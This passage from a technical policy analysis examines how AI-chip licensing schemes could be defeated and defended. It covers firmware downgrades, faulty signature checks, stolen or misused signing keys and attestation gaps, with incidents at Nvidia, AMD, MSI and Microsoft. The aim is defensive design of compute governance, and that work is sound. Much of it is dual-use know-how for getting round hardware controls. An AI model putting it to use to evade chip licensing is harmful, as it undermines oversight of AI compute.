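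The Switch's check was self-enforced, but a loader-enforced check would not have helped, because the boot ROM runs before any loader that an update could replace. Version fuses seem to be a good defense against ordinary downgrades, but they depend entirely on the code that reads them. A similar flaw in an AI chip's boot ROM could let owners remove a whole generation of chips from the licensing scheme, and raising the minimum version would not bring them back.

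### What is known about data center GPUs

Nvidia publishes much less about version checks on its data center GPUs. Its H100 product brief, as Petrie quotes it, attributes rollback protection to a security controller called the CEC. Gu and colleagues identify this as a Microchip part, separate from the GPU, and place it at the start of the boot chain "if present", so some H100 products may lack it. If the CEC stores the minimum firmware version, a workshop that rebuilds circuit boards might be able to replace the CEC without replacing the GPU.

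Nvidia's *Secure AI Compatibility Matrix*, which covers the use of its GPUs in protected computing modes, provides more specific evidence. HGX Hopper is Nvidia's server board carrying several GPUs of the H100's generation. For customers using Secure AI with HGX Hopper firmware 1.8.0 or later, a return to 1.7.1 or earlier "is not supported". Nvidia has evidently set a version limit for GPUs that customers already own.

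"Not supported" does not necessarily mean "impossible". The hardware may refuse the older files, but Nvidia might also have written the note because the protected modes stop working after a downgrade, or because it hadn't tested one. The note does not mention fuses. Nvidia's *Networking ConnectX-8 Firmware Release Notes* use the same phrase for downgrading a network card to a version before 40.45.1020.

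Many owners have probably passed the Hopper limit already. Nvidia's *Version 25.12.2*, the release notes for its DGX H100 and H200 servers, lists a GPU tray package numbered 1.8.1. The earlier *Version 25.10.1* lists a package with the same file name, so DGX owners may have received the change with that release.

Yet the contents page of Nvidia's *DGX H100/H200 Firmware Update Guide*, last updated in July 2026, still lists a chapter called "Forcing a Firmware Downgrade". In an older edition, that chapter gives no version limit. This need not be a contradiction, because the force option may only override the update tool's normal refusal to install an older file, while a deeper check still enforces a minimum version. It is unclear from the published guides whether such a check exists for the GPU's firmware. AMD (2025) also provides a tool that can return its MI200 accelerators to a chosen earlier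 firmware version, where one is available.

Two sources suggest that Nvidia might be able to raise the minimum security version on an H100 after selling it. The switch manual lists a management command that updates this minimum, the lowest version anyone can install, for each protected component. Those components include the NVSwitch chips that connect GPUs, but not the GPUs themselves. An Nvidia advisory explains that Hopper GPUs can permanently switch off faulty memory channels by setting fuses during diagnostics, before a customer returns the product. At least some fuses on these GPUs can therefore change after the sale, but neither source shows that this is true of whatever holds the minimum version.

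It is also unknown how many more times Nvidia can raise the minimum firmware version a chip will accept. Suppose an H100 allowed eight increases and Nvidia had used five. Blocking the firmware from before licensing would use one more, leaving two for bugs in the license check. After a third serious bug, Nvidia could still publish a fix, but could not stop owners from reinstalling the flawed version. Before relying on a retrofit, a regulator would need Nvidia to disclose the number of increases left for every model in the scheme.

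### One old part may be enough

An H100 server has many pieces of firmware, each with its own version number. Nvidia's notes for version 25.10.1 list about two dozen, seven of them on the tray that holds the GPUs. The host computer also sends firmware to the GPU. Gu and colleagues found that after the GPU's security processor has started, the driver sends it signed files for the GSP, the processor that manages the GPU. These files usually come with the driver, so an owner who installs an old driver may also install old GPU firmware.

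If the license check were in the GSP's firmware, a minimum version for the firmware in the GPU's flash memory would not protect it. The security processor would have to check the signature of each file it receives and also compare the file's version with a stored minimum. Gu and colleagues describe the signature checks, but a signature check alone would still accept files from an old driver.

Giving every part of the firmware its own set of fuses would take many fuses. DRIVE needs fewer for the car maker's firmware because the fuses protect only one configuration file, which lists the minimum versions of the other parts. To ban an old release of any part, the car maker issues a new configuration file with a higher minimum for that part, then raises the minimum version of the file itself. DRIVE sets aside 128 fuses to count these increases. Raising the minimum for any part uses up a step of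 the counter, but one counter can cover all the parts.

A system that doesn't check the versions of its components as they start can be made to run old ones with known flaws. In August 2024 Alon Leviev, a researcher at the security company SafeBreach, demonstrated this with an attack he called Windows Downdate. An attacker with administrator rights could take over the update process and make Windows install old versions of important components, including its kernel and the hypervisor that isolates some of its security features. These were genuine Microsoft software, but they brought back flaws that Microsoft had already fixed. Windows still reported that it was fully up to date.

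The issuer of a chip's license could not safely rely on that kind of report, because the record of installed updates no longer matched the code actually running. Microsoft can also trust administrators more than a licensing scheme can, since most people who administer a PC don't want to reinstall its old bugs, but an owner of smuggled chips would. The code that starts each part has to check that part's version every time, even if somebody updated it recently.

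### A newer release can lack the check too

Setting a minimum firmware version blocks lower-numbered versions, on the assumption that every version still allowed enforces the license. Nvidia accidentally broke a similar assumption in 2021. In February it launched the GeForce RTX 3060, a consumer graphics card designed to run at about half speed when mining the cryptocurrency Ethereum, so that miners would leave some cards for gamers. Nvidia said the limit relied on a secure handshake between the driver, the chip and its firmware.

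In March, Nvidia published a driver for developers that removed the limit in some configurations, without anyone having to forge a signature or break the handshake. Nvidia withdrew the driver, explaining that it had inadvertently included code meant for internal development. By then miners had copies that Nvidia couldn't get back.

This wasn't strictly a downgrade, because the driver had a higher version number than the ones available at launch. A minimum version set at launch would therefore have allowed it. To block it, Nvidia would have needed to raise the minimum above the faulty driver's version number on every card, after miners already had a reason to refuse updates.

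Petrie thinks licensing would probably be simpler to build than the mining limiter, because the chip doesn't have to work out what kind of program it is running. That seems right, but the mistake in March 2021 was a failure to control what the company released rather than a failure to recognize mining. It could happen just as easily with a license check.

Chipmakers need internal firmware with protections switched off to test and repair their products. They may also want to sell the same chip without licensing in some countries. A minimum version number can't keep such firmware off exported chips, because it blocks only older versions. For example, if exported chips require at least version 8 and accept the signature on an unlicensed version 10 made for the domestic market, all of them could run it and operate without licenses. The manufacturer should use a separate signing key for such releases,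 or tie each file to the particular chips allowed to run it.

### The cost of raising the minimum too soon

Raising the minimum version as soon as a fix is ready is the simplest policy, but it can leave owners without working firmware. This would happen if version 9 failed to start on some servers whose chips already reject version 8. A faulty update, normally a nuisance, could then disable thousands of processors until the manufacturer produced version 10, and perhaps for longer if the chips couldn't start well enough to install it.

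Firmware releases can have faults. The *Secure AI Compatibility Matrix* recommends HGX Hopper firmware 1.7.0 for one protected mode because version 1.6.0 has a known problem that might make the GPU disappear from the server's internal connection during start-up. An operator who encounters a fault like this will want to go back to the last version that worked.

DRIVE guards against this by keeping two copies of the boot firmware. For the main Nvidia parts, it raises the minimum version set by the fuses only to the lower of the two copies' versions. If one copy is at version 9 and the other at 8, the minimum stays at 8 so that both can still start. This rule works well when the owner cooperates, but the owner of a licensed chip could deliberately leave the spare copy at version 8 to keep the minimum there. To prevent this, the firmware would need to stop accepting new licenses if both copies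 were not updated by a deadline.

An attacker might also raise the minimum firmware version on purpose. If malicious software could set it to 30 while the newest firmware was version 9, the chip would refuse every existing release. *Ratcheting* calls this "malicious over-ratcheting". On chips in secured mode, DRIVE prevents it by locking the fuses against further changes before handing control to the operating system. Licensed AI chips would need the same lock. Without it, a hacker who broke into a data center could permanently disable the chips there without knowing anything about licenses.

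Microsoft has had to weigh the same risks on a very large scale. In January 2022 it fixed a flaw in the Windows boot manager, but PCs still trusted the old copies because their signatures remained valid. In March 2023 researchers reported that malware called BlackLotus was using one of these copies to get past secure boot. Microsoft then began to revoke the old boot managers in stages, at first only for customers who opted in, because the change was hard to reverse and would stop older installation and recovery disks from starting. For a time it left many machines exposed to a known attack rather than risk breaking them. A chip licensing regulator would face pressure to make the same choice, and chip owners would have a motive to exploit the delay.

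A manufacturer can let owners reverse some updates by giving each release a security version separate from its ordinary version number. Releases 9.0, 9.1 and 9.2 might all have security version 9, so an owner who had trouble with 9.2 could return to 9.1. The manufacturer would raise the security version only when a release fixed a way around the license check. It could also update a small share of chips first, wait a couple of weeks for faults to appear, and then raise the minimum security version on the rest. The wait would give anyone who had worked out the bug more time to exploit it, so for each fix the manufacturer would have to judge how likely it was that someone already knew of the bug.

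### When every signed release has to be sound

An attacker needs only one exploitable release at or above the minimum version. Suppose a manufacturer publishes a release every three months for five years, making 20 in all, and each has an independent 5% chance of containing a way around the license check that somebody eventually finds. If the minimum never rises, the chance of at least one is

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%

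The 5% is an assumption, but the result shows how quickly small risks add up. At 10% per release, the figure is 88%.

AI systems are likely to raise the chance that somebody finds any given bug. DARPA, the US military's research agency, finished a two-year contest in August 2025 in which automated systems searched widely used open-source software for flaws. They found most of the flaws the organizers had planted, along with 18 real ones. AI systems have become much more capable since then, and an owner of smuggled chips has plenty of computing power to run such a search. A licensing scheme designed in late 2026 therefore shouldn't rely on a shortage of experts to keep bugs hidden.

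This evidence applies only indirectly to GPU firmware. The contest's systems worked with source code, while most of the firmware involved in Nvidia's protected modes is closed, which makes the search harder. But closed code is weak protection over five years, particularly because the owner can keep every old release and search it again whenever a better tool appears.

The manufacturer can use the same tools, and it also has the source code and can look for bugs before it signs a release. If better tools doubled an attacker's chance of finding a bug, but the manufacturer's own search had already removed half the bugs, the risk per release would not change. The two sides might therefore be fairly evenly matched on new firmware, but attackers have the advantage on old firmware, because the manufacturer can't fix a file it has already signed and can only ban it.

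That is a good argument for raising the minimum on a schedule, even when nobody has reported a bug. If the minimum followed each quarterly release after a short trial period, an attacker would have one or two releases to search instead of 20. Quarterly increases over five years would use 20 steps, which would fit within the 32 field fuses DRIVE has for its main boot firmware. Monthly increases would need 60, which is too many. Any fuses the chip uses to record spent licenses would also leave fewer for this purpose.

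A manufacturer could reduce the risk further by making the license check small and separate from the rest of the firmware, so that most updates leave it unchanged. Petrie recommends thorough testing of every version and review by researchers independent of the chipmaker, which may care mainly about keeping costs and customer complaints low. None of this protects against theft of the manufacturer's signing key, because the thief can sign firmware with any version number.

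A security block in hardware is a small, fixed circuit, so there would be no older version to go back to. Reviewers could also examine it far more thoroughly than a large body of firmware that changes every few months. But any bug they missed could not be patched and would remain in every chip until the chip wore out.

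## Can someone other than the issuer produce valid licenses?

Counters, nonces and device IDs limit what an owner can do with licenses the issuer has signed, but they don't stop someone who can produce valid signatures. A forger only has to read the chip's ID and its current nonce or last used license ID, write a license with the right values, and sign it. The chip will accept the license because the signature is its only evidence of who wrote it.

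A forger could also use licenses to disable chips. Under Petrie's greater-than rule, a chip that accepts a license with a very large ID will reject every ordinary license afterwards. A hacker who had broken into a competitor's data center could load such a license on every chip there. The firmware can limit this by rejecting any license whose ID is too far above the last accepted ID.

An attacker has five ways to get a valid signature, or one that the chip takes for valid:

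| Route | What the attacker does | What has failed |
|---|---|---|
| Break the algorithm | Computes the private key from the public key | The mathematics |
| Exploit a faulty check | Finds a file that the chip wrongly accepts | The chip's code or circuit |
| Steal the private key | Copies it from the issuer | The issuer's storage |
| Replace the public key | Makes the chip trust the attacker's key instead | The chip's protection of that key |
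| Take over the requesting service | Asks the issuer's own equipment to sign | The issuer's approval process |

### Could someone break the algorithm?

Petrie's security blocks check signatures made with ECDSA, a widely used scheme based on elliptic curves. Without a quantum computer, the best known attack on a standard 256-bit key takes roughly 2¹²⁸ steps, or about ten trillion years at 10¹⁸ steps a second.

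A large enough quantum computer could do it far faster. No publicly known machine is large enough, but a chip may have to rely on ECDSA for a long time. If a manufacturer finalized a circuit in 2027 and sold the chip until 2029, and customers used it for five years, the last chips would still be checking ECDSA signatures in 2034. In a 2024 draft, the US standards agency NIST proposed to disallow ECDSA after 2035, which leaves very little margin.

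Petrie would make several of the block designs quantum-resistant and describes the available algorithms as still under review, but NIST had already published its first standards for general-purpose quantum-resistant signatures in August 2024. The main difficulty now is size. The smallest signature in ML-DSA, one of those standards, takes 2,420 bytes, compared with 64 for ECDSA. A chip with 10,000 blocks would need about 24 MB of signatures for each round of licenses. A data center could easily deliver that, but the circuit that checks the signatures would probably be much larger than Petrie's 40,000 transistors.

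Mixing algorithms helps only if the attacker has to defeat all of them. Petrie's chip meets this condition because it can't compute correctly while a large share of its blocks are locked. Firmware that supports two algorithms should require both signatures on every license. If it accepted either signature alone, a forger would only need to break the weaker algorithm.

Petrie also suggests blocks that share a secret 256-bit key with the issuer and use no public key. Quantum computers threaten this kind of cryptography much less than public-key cryptography, but the issuer must store a copy of every secret key. For a million chips with 1,000 such blocks each, the keys would take up 32 GB, which would fit on a cheap memory stick.

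### AMD's faulty signature check

An attacker may not need to break the algorithm if the chip uses it incorrectly. This happened with AMD's microcode, the code inside a processor that helps define how it carries out instructions. AMD signs its microcode updates, but Google researchers found a way to make its processors accept updates that AMD hadn't signed.

*AMD Microcode Signature Verification Vulnerability* (Solar Designer, 2025), a post to a security mailing list, quotes Google's explanation of the flaw. A signature normally covers a file's hash, a short number computed from its contents. With a secure hash function, nobody can feasibly find two files with the same hash, so a signature on one file is useless for another. AMD instead used CMAC, a function for authenticating messages between parties who share a secret key. CMAC doesn't provide the same guarantee against someone who knows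 the key.

Every processor had to contain the CMAC key to check updates, so an attacker needed to learn it from only one of them. The key was also an example printed in a NIST publication, and AMD had used it from its first generation of Zen processors until at least the fourth. The processors used CMAC to check both AMD's public key and the update, so neither check was reliable.

AMD's bulletin lists affected server processors from the EPYC 7001 series to the 9005 series but gives no estimate of how many there are. AMD added Zen 5 processors to the list in April 2025, two months after first publishing the bulletin. *AMD CPU Microcode Signature Verification Vulnerability* (2025), a June notice from the server maker MiTAC, repeats AMD's statement that it had received no reports of a real attack.

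The repair was slow. According to the advisory quoted in an earlier post by Solar Designer, Google reported the flaw in September 2024, AMD sent customers a fix in December, and the flaw was made public in February 2025. AMD replaced CMAC with a secure hash function and updated its security processor so that the new check would be in place before anyone could load false microcode. But each computer's manufacturer has to supply the update. Ubuntu's *EntrySign* (2026), published 14 months after the disclosure, warned that an operating system update alone could not fully fix the problem. Ubuntu was then still adapting its older releases to the new microcode format.

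The flaw also became known before the disclosure, because in January 2025 the computer maker ASUS mentioned it in the notes for a firmware update that included the fix. ASUS removed the mention within a day or so, but by then people were already discussing how to extract the patch.

The attack required administrator access, which is the most worrying detail for chip licensing. That requirement makes it harder for an outsider to attack somebody else's server, but the owner of a licensed chip already has this access and could decline the repair. A similar mistake in a security block's circuit would be permanent, so the best protection is to use a standard signature scheme unchanged and have outside experts examine the circuit before manufacture.

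### Stolen keys

In February 2022 a group called Lapsus$ broke into Nvidia and later published some of what it stole, including two code-signing certificates. Windows uses these certificates to confirm that a program or driver comes from Nvidia. By early March, ThreatDown's *Stolen Nvidia certificates used to sign malware* (2022) reported that criminals were signing malware with them.

Both certificates had already expired. HotHardware's *Oh Great, Hackers Are Using Stolen NVIDIA Certificates To Sign Windows Malware* gives their validity periods as 2011 to 2014 and 2015 to 2018, and explains that Windows still accepted expired certificates for drivers. According to *Nvidia hackers release code-signing certificates that malware can abuse*, newer versions of Windows 10 with secure boot required a stricter type of certificate, so malicious kernel code mainly threatened older systems. There is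 no public count of the computers at risk. ITPro's *Leaked Nvidia certificates used to sign malware bypassing Windows detection* (2022) reports advice that administrators block the certificates with their own policies, and quotes a consultant who expected Microsoft to revoke them soon.

The stolen certificates were for Windows software, and there is no public evidence that the thieves took the key that signs Nvidia's GPU firmware. Still, the case shows that an expiry date works only if the device enforces it, and a licensed chip can't do that without a trustworthy clock.

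The theft from MSI, a Taiwanese computer maker, did more lasting damage. MSI disclosed a cyberattack in April 2023, and the attackers published the stolen files. The security company Binarly found that they included private keys for signing the firmware of 57 MSI products and Intel Boot Guard keys for 116. Boot Guard is Intel's version of secure boot. The computer maker permanently burns a fingerprint of its public key into the hardware, and the machine accepts start-up firmware only if the matching private key signed it. MSI couldn't change the fingerprint in machines it had already sold, so it couldn't fully repair them. It advised customers to download firmware only from its official website, but a licensing scheme has to restrain customers who would want to install forged firmware. The number of machines affected is not public.

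An issuer can also leak its private key through its licenses if it uses the same secret random number in more than one ECDSA signature. Sony made this mistake with the PlayStation 3, and in 2010 hackers used its published signatures to recover one of its signing keys. An issuer that signs thousands of licenses a second would give attackers plenty of signatures to search. It can avoid the risk by using a standard method that computes each secret number from the private key and the text of the license, without a random number generator.

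### Where the chip keeps the issuer's public key

After a theft, the issuer can easily generate a new pair of keys. The hard part is getting chips to trust the new public key and reject the old one. How far this is possible depends on where the chip keeps the key:

| Location | After the issuer's private key is stolen | Who can replace the public key |
|---|---|---|
| Firmware | The manufacturer releases firmware with a new public key | Anyone who can sign firmware |
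| Fuses | The chip can switch to a spare key, if it has one | Nobody, beyond the spares written at the factory |
| Mask ROM | The chip trusts the stolen key for life | Nobody, once the chip exists |

Petrie's 2024 design stores the public key in firmware, while the later design stores it in mask ROM, memory whose contents are part of the circuit pattern. Petrie prefers mask ROM to antifuses because the factory can't write the wrong key into it, by accident or on purpose. Someone could still change the pattern before manufacture, so Petrie proposes auditing the final design, then taking apart and photographing a sample of the finished chips. A small sample should be enough to catch a changed key, because all chips made from one set of masks contain the same key.

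If the public key is in firmware, the owner has to cooperate to replace it. The manufacturer releases a new version, say version 10, with the new public key. The owner installs it, and the chip raises its minimum version to 10 so that it can't go back to firmware that accepts licenses signed with the stolen key. The issuer then signs new licenses with the new private key. Honest owners lose any spare licenses signed with the old key, but the issuer can replace them.

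As with other firmware fixes, the update mainly protects chips still with honest owners. An owner who has forged licenses won't install version 10, so their chips will keep trusting the stolen key, just as they would if the key were in mask ROM.

With mask ROM, the risk lasts longer. With the dates used above, the private key would have to stay secret from 2027 to 2034, and a theft in the first year would affect every chip made from those masks. The manufacturer could put a new key in later chips only by changing the masks.

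### The manufacturer's firmware key

Whoever controls the manufacturer's firmware-signing key can bypass the licensing scheme without the issuer's key by signing firmware that ignores licenses. Moving the issuer's public key to fuses wouldn't prevent this if firmware still checked the licenses, because the false firmware could ignore that key.

The issuer might protect its own key perfectly and still lose control of the chips. Suppose each of the two keys has an independent 1% chance of theft each year. Over five years, the chance of losing the issuer's key is 4.9%, but the chance of losing at least one of the two is

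1 − 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 9.6%

The 1% is only an illustration. In practice, the manufacturer's key may be at greater risk, because staff must use it for every firmware release and many people contribute to the code. Petrie points out that an attacker could also persuade an employee to add a back door to the firmware or make a modified version of it. The manufacturer would then sign that firmware as usual, so the attacker would not need to steal the key.

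The manufacturer's key could also let one party bypass an international agreement. Three governments could agree that no chip may run without approval from two of them, but the chipmaker alone, or the government with power over it, could use the key to release firmware that ignores this requirement.

A chip could instead require two signatures on its firmware, one from the manufacturer and one from the issuer or an independent reviewer. Caliptra, an open security design whose developers include AMD, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, already has a similar feature, with separate signatures from the chip's vendor and its owner. For licensing, the second signature would have to come from a body that the owner doesn't control. The chip's permanent start-up code would have to support this, so a firmware update probably couldn't add it to existing chips. The second signer would also have to read and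 test the code, since otherwise it could approve a back door added by the manufacturer.

With hardware security blocks, the manufacturer could still ship a compromised circuit, but it couldn't unlock chips already sold by signing a file.

### Using the issuer's key without stealing it

A hardware security module, or HSM, is a hardened device that stores a private key and signs messages without releasing it. Petrie recommends that the issuer use HSMs. An HSM makes the key much harder to copy, and might have prevented thefts like the ones at Nvidia and MSI if the keys had never existed as ordinary files.

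But an HSM can't determine whether a chip should have a license. Another computer examines the application, checks the list of approved chips, and sends the HSM a license to sign. If an attacker takes over that computer, the HSM will sign the attacker's licenses too, and the signatures will be genuine. Replacing the key afterwards would not remove the attacker, who controls the computer and never had to extract the key from the HSM.

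The damage depends on how the chips prevent replay. With counters, an intruder can request licenses far in advance. Suppose they want five years of daily licenses for 10,000 smuggled chips:

10,000 × 1,825 = 18.25 million licenses

At 1,000 signatures a second, the service would finish in about five hours. A million lawful chips need only about 12 licenses a second on average, so the issuer could limit the HSM to 20 signatures a second. The same job would then take over ten days, even if the intruder used all the capacity, and lawful owners would soon notice that their licenses weren't arriving.

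With random nonces, the intruder can obtain only one license for each open nonce. If the issuer also caps the allowance in each license, the intruder must keep their access to the service or regain it repeatedly. Without a cap, one license could last for the life of the chip.

Nvidia's license server shows that services of this kind can have serious flaws. Customers run the server themselves to license Nvidia's vGPU software, which lets several virtual machines share a GPU. It doesn't control whether the chip itself can run. In September 2025 Nvidia disclosed a flaw in the server, CVE-2025-23293, which the public vulnerability database GCVE (2025) classifies as missing authentication for a critical function. This means the server allowed an important action without properly checking who had requested it.

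The flaw scored 8.7 out of 10 for severity and affected all versions before 3.5.1 and 3.1.7, which fixed it. GCVE does not give the number of affected servers. A US government assessment in the record listed no known exploitation as of the day of publication.

Accounts of what an attacker could do are inconsistent. The GCVE text, supplied by Nvidia, mentions disclosure of information, but its severity score is based on no loss of confidentiality and serious harm to the server's data and operation. The UAE Cyber Security Council's *Security Updates-NVIDIA License System (DLS)* (2025), citing Nvidia's bulletin, says a user could run commands on the server without logging in. That fits the score better, so the GCVE description may be a mistake. Neither account reports that an attacker could forge licenses, so the case is evidence only that license servers can be vulnerable.

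NVIDIA's *Delegated License Service Release Notes* for the earlier version 3.1.1 list two more faults. When the server used a company's central directory for logins, everyone in the directory could log in, and administrators couldn't restrict access to chosen employees. The server could also delete its records of granted licenses too early when its disk was filling up. The first fault would make it hard for an issuer to keep intruders out, and the second might leave the issuer unable to work out which licenses an intruder had obtained. AhnLab's *NVIDIA (License System) Products February 2026 Security Update Advisory* (2026) lists version 3.6 and earlier among the products that needed another fix.

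An issuer can reduce the risk by separating the computers that sign licenses from those that deliver them. Petrie suggests that chipmakers could distribute approved licenses from their existing servers, which would need no access to the signing key. A hacker who took over one of these servers could delay or copy licenses, but each license would still work only on the chip it named.

### Limiting what a stolen key can sign

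The issuer can keep its most important private key, the root key, offline and sign licenses with temporary keys. The root key signs a certificate for each temporary key, and every license comes with the certificate for the key that signed it. The chip, which stores only the public half of the root key, checks that the root key signed the certificate and that the temporary key signed the license. The root key can stay in a vault except for a few hours a month, when staff bring it out to sign the next certificate.

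If someone steals the current signing key, the issuer can switch to a new one without changing anything on the chip, but the chip must also stop accepting the stolen key. An expiry date won't achieve this if the chip has no trustworthy clock, and a dishonest owner won't load a list of cancelled keys.

If a chip has a license counter, the certificate can also limit a signing key to a range of license IDs. Suppose licenses are daily and every chip's IDs follow the calendar. The certificate for key 11 allows it to sign only licenses 301 to 330, each with at most one day of work. Someone who steals key 11 can run a chip for no more than 30 days, because license 331 needs key 12. If the chip has already used license 315, they can get at most 15 days.

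The same certificate would limit an intruder in the signing service, who could no longer request five years of licenses in one night. However, the issuer must destroy each signing key when its period ends. Otherwise, anyone who found the old keys could forge licenses 201 to 300, and a chip whose last license was number 200 would accept them.

This method doesn't work for licenses that contain only a random nonce, because a certificate can't specify in advance which nonces a key may sign licenses for. Counters therefore make it easier to limit what a stolen signing key can do to a chip without a clock, while random nonces protect better against a short intrusion into the signing service. A license could contain both a nonce and an ID to get both benefits, but the chip would need permanent memory for the counter.

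The separate batch keys that Petrie suggests would also limit the damage from a theft. If a million chips were split into 20 equal batches, one stolen key would affect 5% of them. The other batches are protected only if the issuer stores the keys separately, because a thief who can copy one file from a server can usually copy 20. The MSI leak covered many products at once, so an issuer should expect an intruder who reaches one key to look for the others. In the mask ROM design, each new batch key also requires a change to the masks, which makes small batches expensive.

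### Two signatures out of three

The issuer can also divide the power to sign among several bodies. Petrie suggests that each license might need signatures from several regulators, or from a fraction of them such as two-thirds. For example, if three regulators each have their own private key, the chip could store all three public keys and accept a license signed by any two of the regulators.

| What happens to the keys | Can the thief sign licenses? | Can the regulators sign licenses? |
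|---|---|---|
| Someone steals A's key | No | Yes |
| A loses its key | No thief | Yes, B and C can sign |
| Someone steals A's key, and B loses its own | No | Yes, A and C can sign |
| Someone steals A's and B's keys | Yes | Yes |
| A and B lose their keys | No thief | No |

One theft gives the thief no usable licenses, and one loss doesn't stop lawful chips. To compare this with other arrangements, suppose each key has an independent 1% chance of theft and a 1% chance of loss in a year:

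| Signatures required | Chance that a thief can sign | Chance that nobody can sign |
|---|---|---|
| One key, no copies | 1% | 1% |
| Any one of three | 3% | 0.0001% |
| Two of three | 0.03% | 0.03% |
| All three | 0.0001% | 3% |

If a license needs two of three keys, and each key has an independent 1% chance of being stolen, the chance that a thief gets enough keys to forge one is 3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.0003. Requiring all three keys protects best against theft, but losing one key would stop every chip. In practice, the risks are unlikely to be independent. If all three regulators used the same model of HSM, one flaw in it could expose every key, so they should use different equipment as well as different buildings.

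The chip has to confirm that the two signatures come from different keys. If its firmware only counted valid signatures, a thief with one key could sign twice. The regulators must also check each application separately. If regulator B automatically signed everything regulator A had approved, an attacker who took over A's service would get both signatures.

The same rule decides who can block a license. When two of three regulators must sign, one can't stop a chip by refusing, but two can. If six of nine had to sign, any four could block the license. A group of states would probably choose these numbers for political reasons as much as for security.

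The regulators could instead use a threshold signature, in which each holds a share of one private key and enough of them work together to produce a single ordinary signature. The chip then needs only one public key and one check, which suits small security blocks. The regulators can also periodically replace their shares, which makes a single stolen share useless. The public key stays the same, which is very helpful when it is in mask ROM and can't be changed. The disadvantage is complexity. In 2023 the company Fireblocks disclosed flaws in several cryptocurrency wallets' threshold systems that could have let an attacker recover the full private key.

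### What if the issuer's key is destroyed?

If every copy of the private key disappeared, the issuer could not sign new licenses, and lawful chips would stop as their remaining licenses ran out. With weekly licenses and no spares, all of a country's AI chips could stop within seven days. A foreign military, an extortionist or a disgruntled employee might destroy the copies deliberately.

Petrie recommends several encrypted backups in different places. Each full backup protects against destruction but gives thieves another target, so three copies of one key carry the same risks as the "any one of three" arrangement above. The issuer can avoid this by splitting the backup into three shares, any two of which can restore the key.

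A firmware-based scheme can also recover if the manufacturer uses its firmware key to release an update with a new issuer's public key. This power to override the license check is dangerous in normal operation but would be very valuable here. Halted chips must still be able to install the update, so the firmware should stop only their computing work when a license runs out.

A chip with its only issuer key in mask ROM would have no such remedy. The designer could include a second public key for emergencies and keep the matching private key in secure storage, split among several parties. They would have to guard their shares for as long as the chips were in use, since anyone who obtained enough shares could license every chip.

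## How can an issuer check a distant chip and recover after an attack?

Most repairs to a broken licensing scheme reach a chip as new firmware, perhaps with a higher minimum version or a new public key for the issuer. The owner has to install the firmware, and the issuer is usually far away. Before signing another license, the issuer therefore needs better evidence than the owner's word that the chip has been updated. Attestation, a report that the chip signs with its own secret key, can provide some of that evidence.

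### How a chip reports its firmware

Nvidia's data center GPUs can already produce such reports. Customers use them to confirm that a GPU is protecting their data, but an issuer could follow the same steps. Gu and colleagues reconstructed the process for the H100:

1. The verifier, which here would be the issuer, collects the chip's certificates and checks them against its own copy of Nvidia's root certificate. It also asks an Nvidia server whether Nvidia has revoked any of them.
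2. The verifier sends the chip a nonce and asks for a report.
3. The chip signs a report containing the nonce, its driver and firmware versions, and 64 measurement records. Each record holds a hash of one component, such as a piece of firmware or a configuration.
4. The verifier checks the signature and the nonce.
5. The verifier downloads Nvidia's signed reference values for the versions named in the report and compares them with the measurements.

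Nvidia's software turns the outcome into a list of claims, which NVIDIA's *GPU Claims* defines one by one. Intel (2026), whose own attestation service passes GPU evidence to Nvidia for checking, published an example with two GPUs of the Blackwell generation, which followed the H100's. These are the claims that matter most for licensing:

| Claim | What the issuer learns | Value in Intel's example |
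|---|---|---|
| Nonce match | The report answers this request and no earlier one | True |
| Entity ID | Which chip signed | A different long number for each GPU |
| Secure boot | Whether the start-up signature check is on | True |
| Debug status | Whether the chip's debugging facilities are on | Disabled |
| Driver version | Which driver the GPU is using | 590.48.01 |
| vBIOS version | Which version of the GPU's start-up firmware it has | 97.00.D9.00.35 |
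| Measurement result | Whether the measurements match Nvidia's reference values | Success |

The nonce prevents replay, as it does in a license request, but here the issuer chooses it. Suppose a chip runs firmware version 9 on Monday and signs an acceptable report containing nonce 5201. The owner saves the report, reinstalls version 8 on Thursday, and receives a new request with nonce 7746. The saved report still has a valid signature, but it contains 5201, so the issuer rejects it. If the owner changes the nonce to 7746, the signature is no longer valid.

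The nonce is particularly important because the chip's certificates may never expire. In Intel's example, the GPU's certificate chain expires on the last day of the year 9999. Without a nonce, a saved report could pass until Nvidia revoked the certificate. Nvidia's software also uses a nonce when it checks whether a certificate has been revoked, so an owner can't replay an old response that lists the certificate as good.

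An old but genuine firmware release can pass measurement, because the verifier downloads the reference values for whichever version the chip reports. The issuer therefore needs a separate rule, such as "reject anything below version 9", and has to update it as people find bugs.

The issuer would also depend on Nvidia's servers. Intel warns that its service returns no result for a GPU if Nvidia's verification service is unavailable. A verifier can run the comparison on its own machines, but it still needs Nvidia's reference values and revocation data. An issuer should check chips well before their licenses run out, so that a short outage at Nvidia doesn't stop lawful data centers.

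### New firmware today, old firmware tomorrow

A report describes the chip at the moment it signs. Nothing in the claims above prevents the owner from getting a good report on version 9, collecting a license, and reinstalling version 7 the next day. Whether the chip allows that depends on its stored minimum version. As before, version 7 has no license check, version 8 has a buggy one, and version 9 fixes the bug:

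| Version in the report | Stored minimum | What the owner can do after the report |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 7 | Return to version 7 and run without licenses |
| 9 | 8 | Return to version 8 and use the bug |
| 9 | 9 | Neither |

If the report contains only the running version, the three chips look identical. Petrie therefore wants the report to include the stored minimum too, and suggests adding a field for it if there isn't one. He also wants evidence of which licenses the chip has used.

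Neither item is among the 31 detailed claims in the current version of Nvidia's list. This is fairly good evidence that an issuer can't get them today, though the list may be incomplete or out of date. According to the list, one check accepts only two older GPU generations, yet a Blackwell GPU passes it in Intel's example. One of the 64 measurements might cover the minimum version indirectly. But a hash can only confirm a value the verifier already expects, and Nvidia would have to disclose which record to look at, so a plain number in the signed report would be much more useful.

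AMD's server processors already report two firmware versions to a remote verifier: the one now running and the "anti-rollback minimum", the oldest version the chip will still accept. In AMD's slides *AMD SEV-SNP Attestation*, Powell (2022) marks the running version as merely informational and tells the verifier to check whether the minimum version fixes every vulnerability it cares about. The two versions can differ because an operator may try new firmware before committing to it. That would suit a licensing scheme well, since an owner could test version 9 for a few days and then commit to it to qualify for the next license.

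The record of used licenses would help the issuer limit stockpiling. If the issuer has signed licenses up to number 20 and the chip reports that it last used number 17, the owner has at most three in reserve. An issuer that allows two spares would sign no more until the chip had used another. This wouldn't disadvantage an honest owner, because a chip with three unused licenses doesn't need a fourth yet.

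An attested record is only as reliable as the memory that holds it. If the owner can restore an old copy of that memory, the chip will sign a report containing the old number. Similarly, a report that the minimum firmware version is 9 has little value unless the code that starts the chip refuses version 8.

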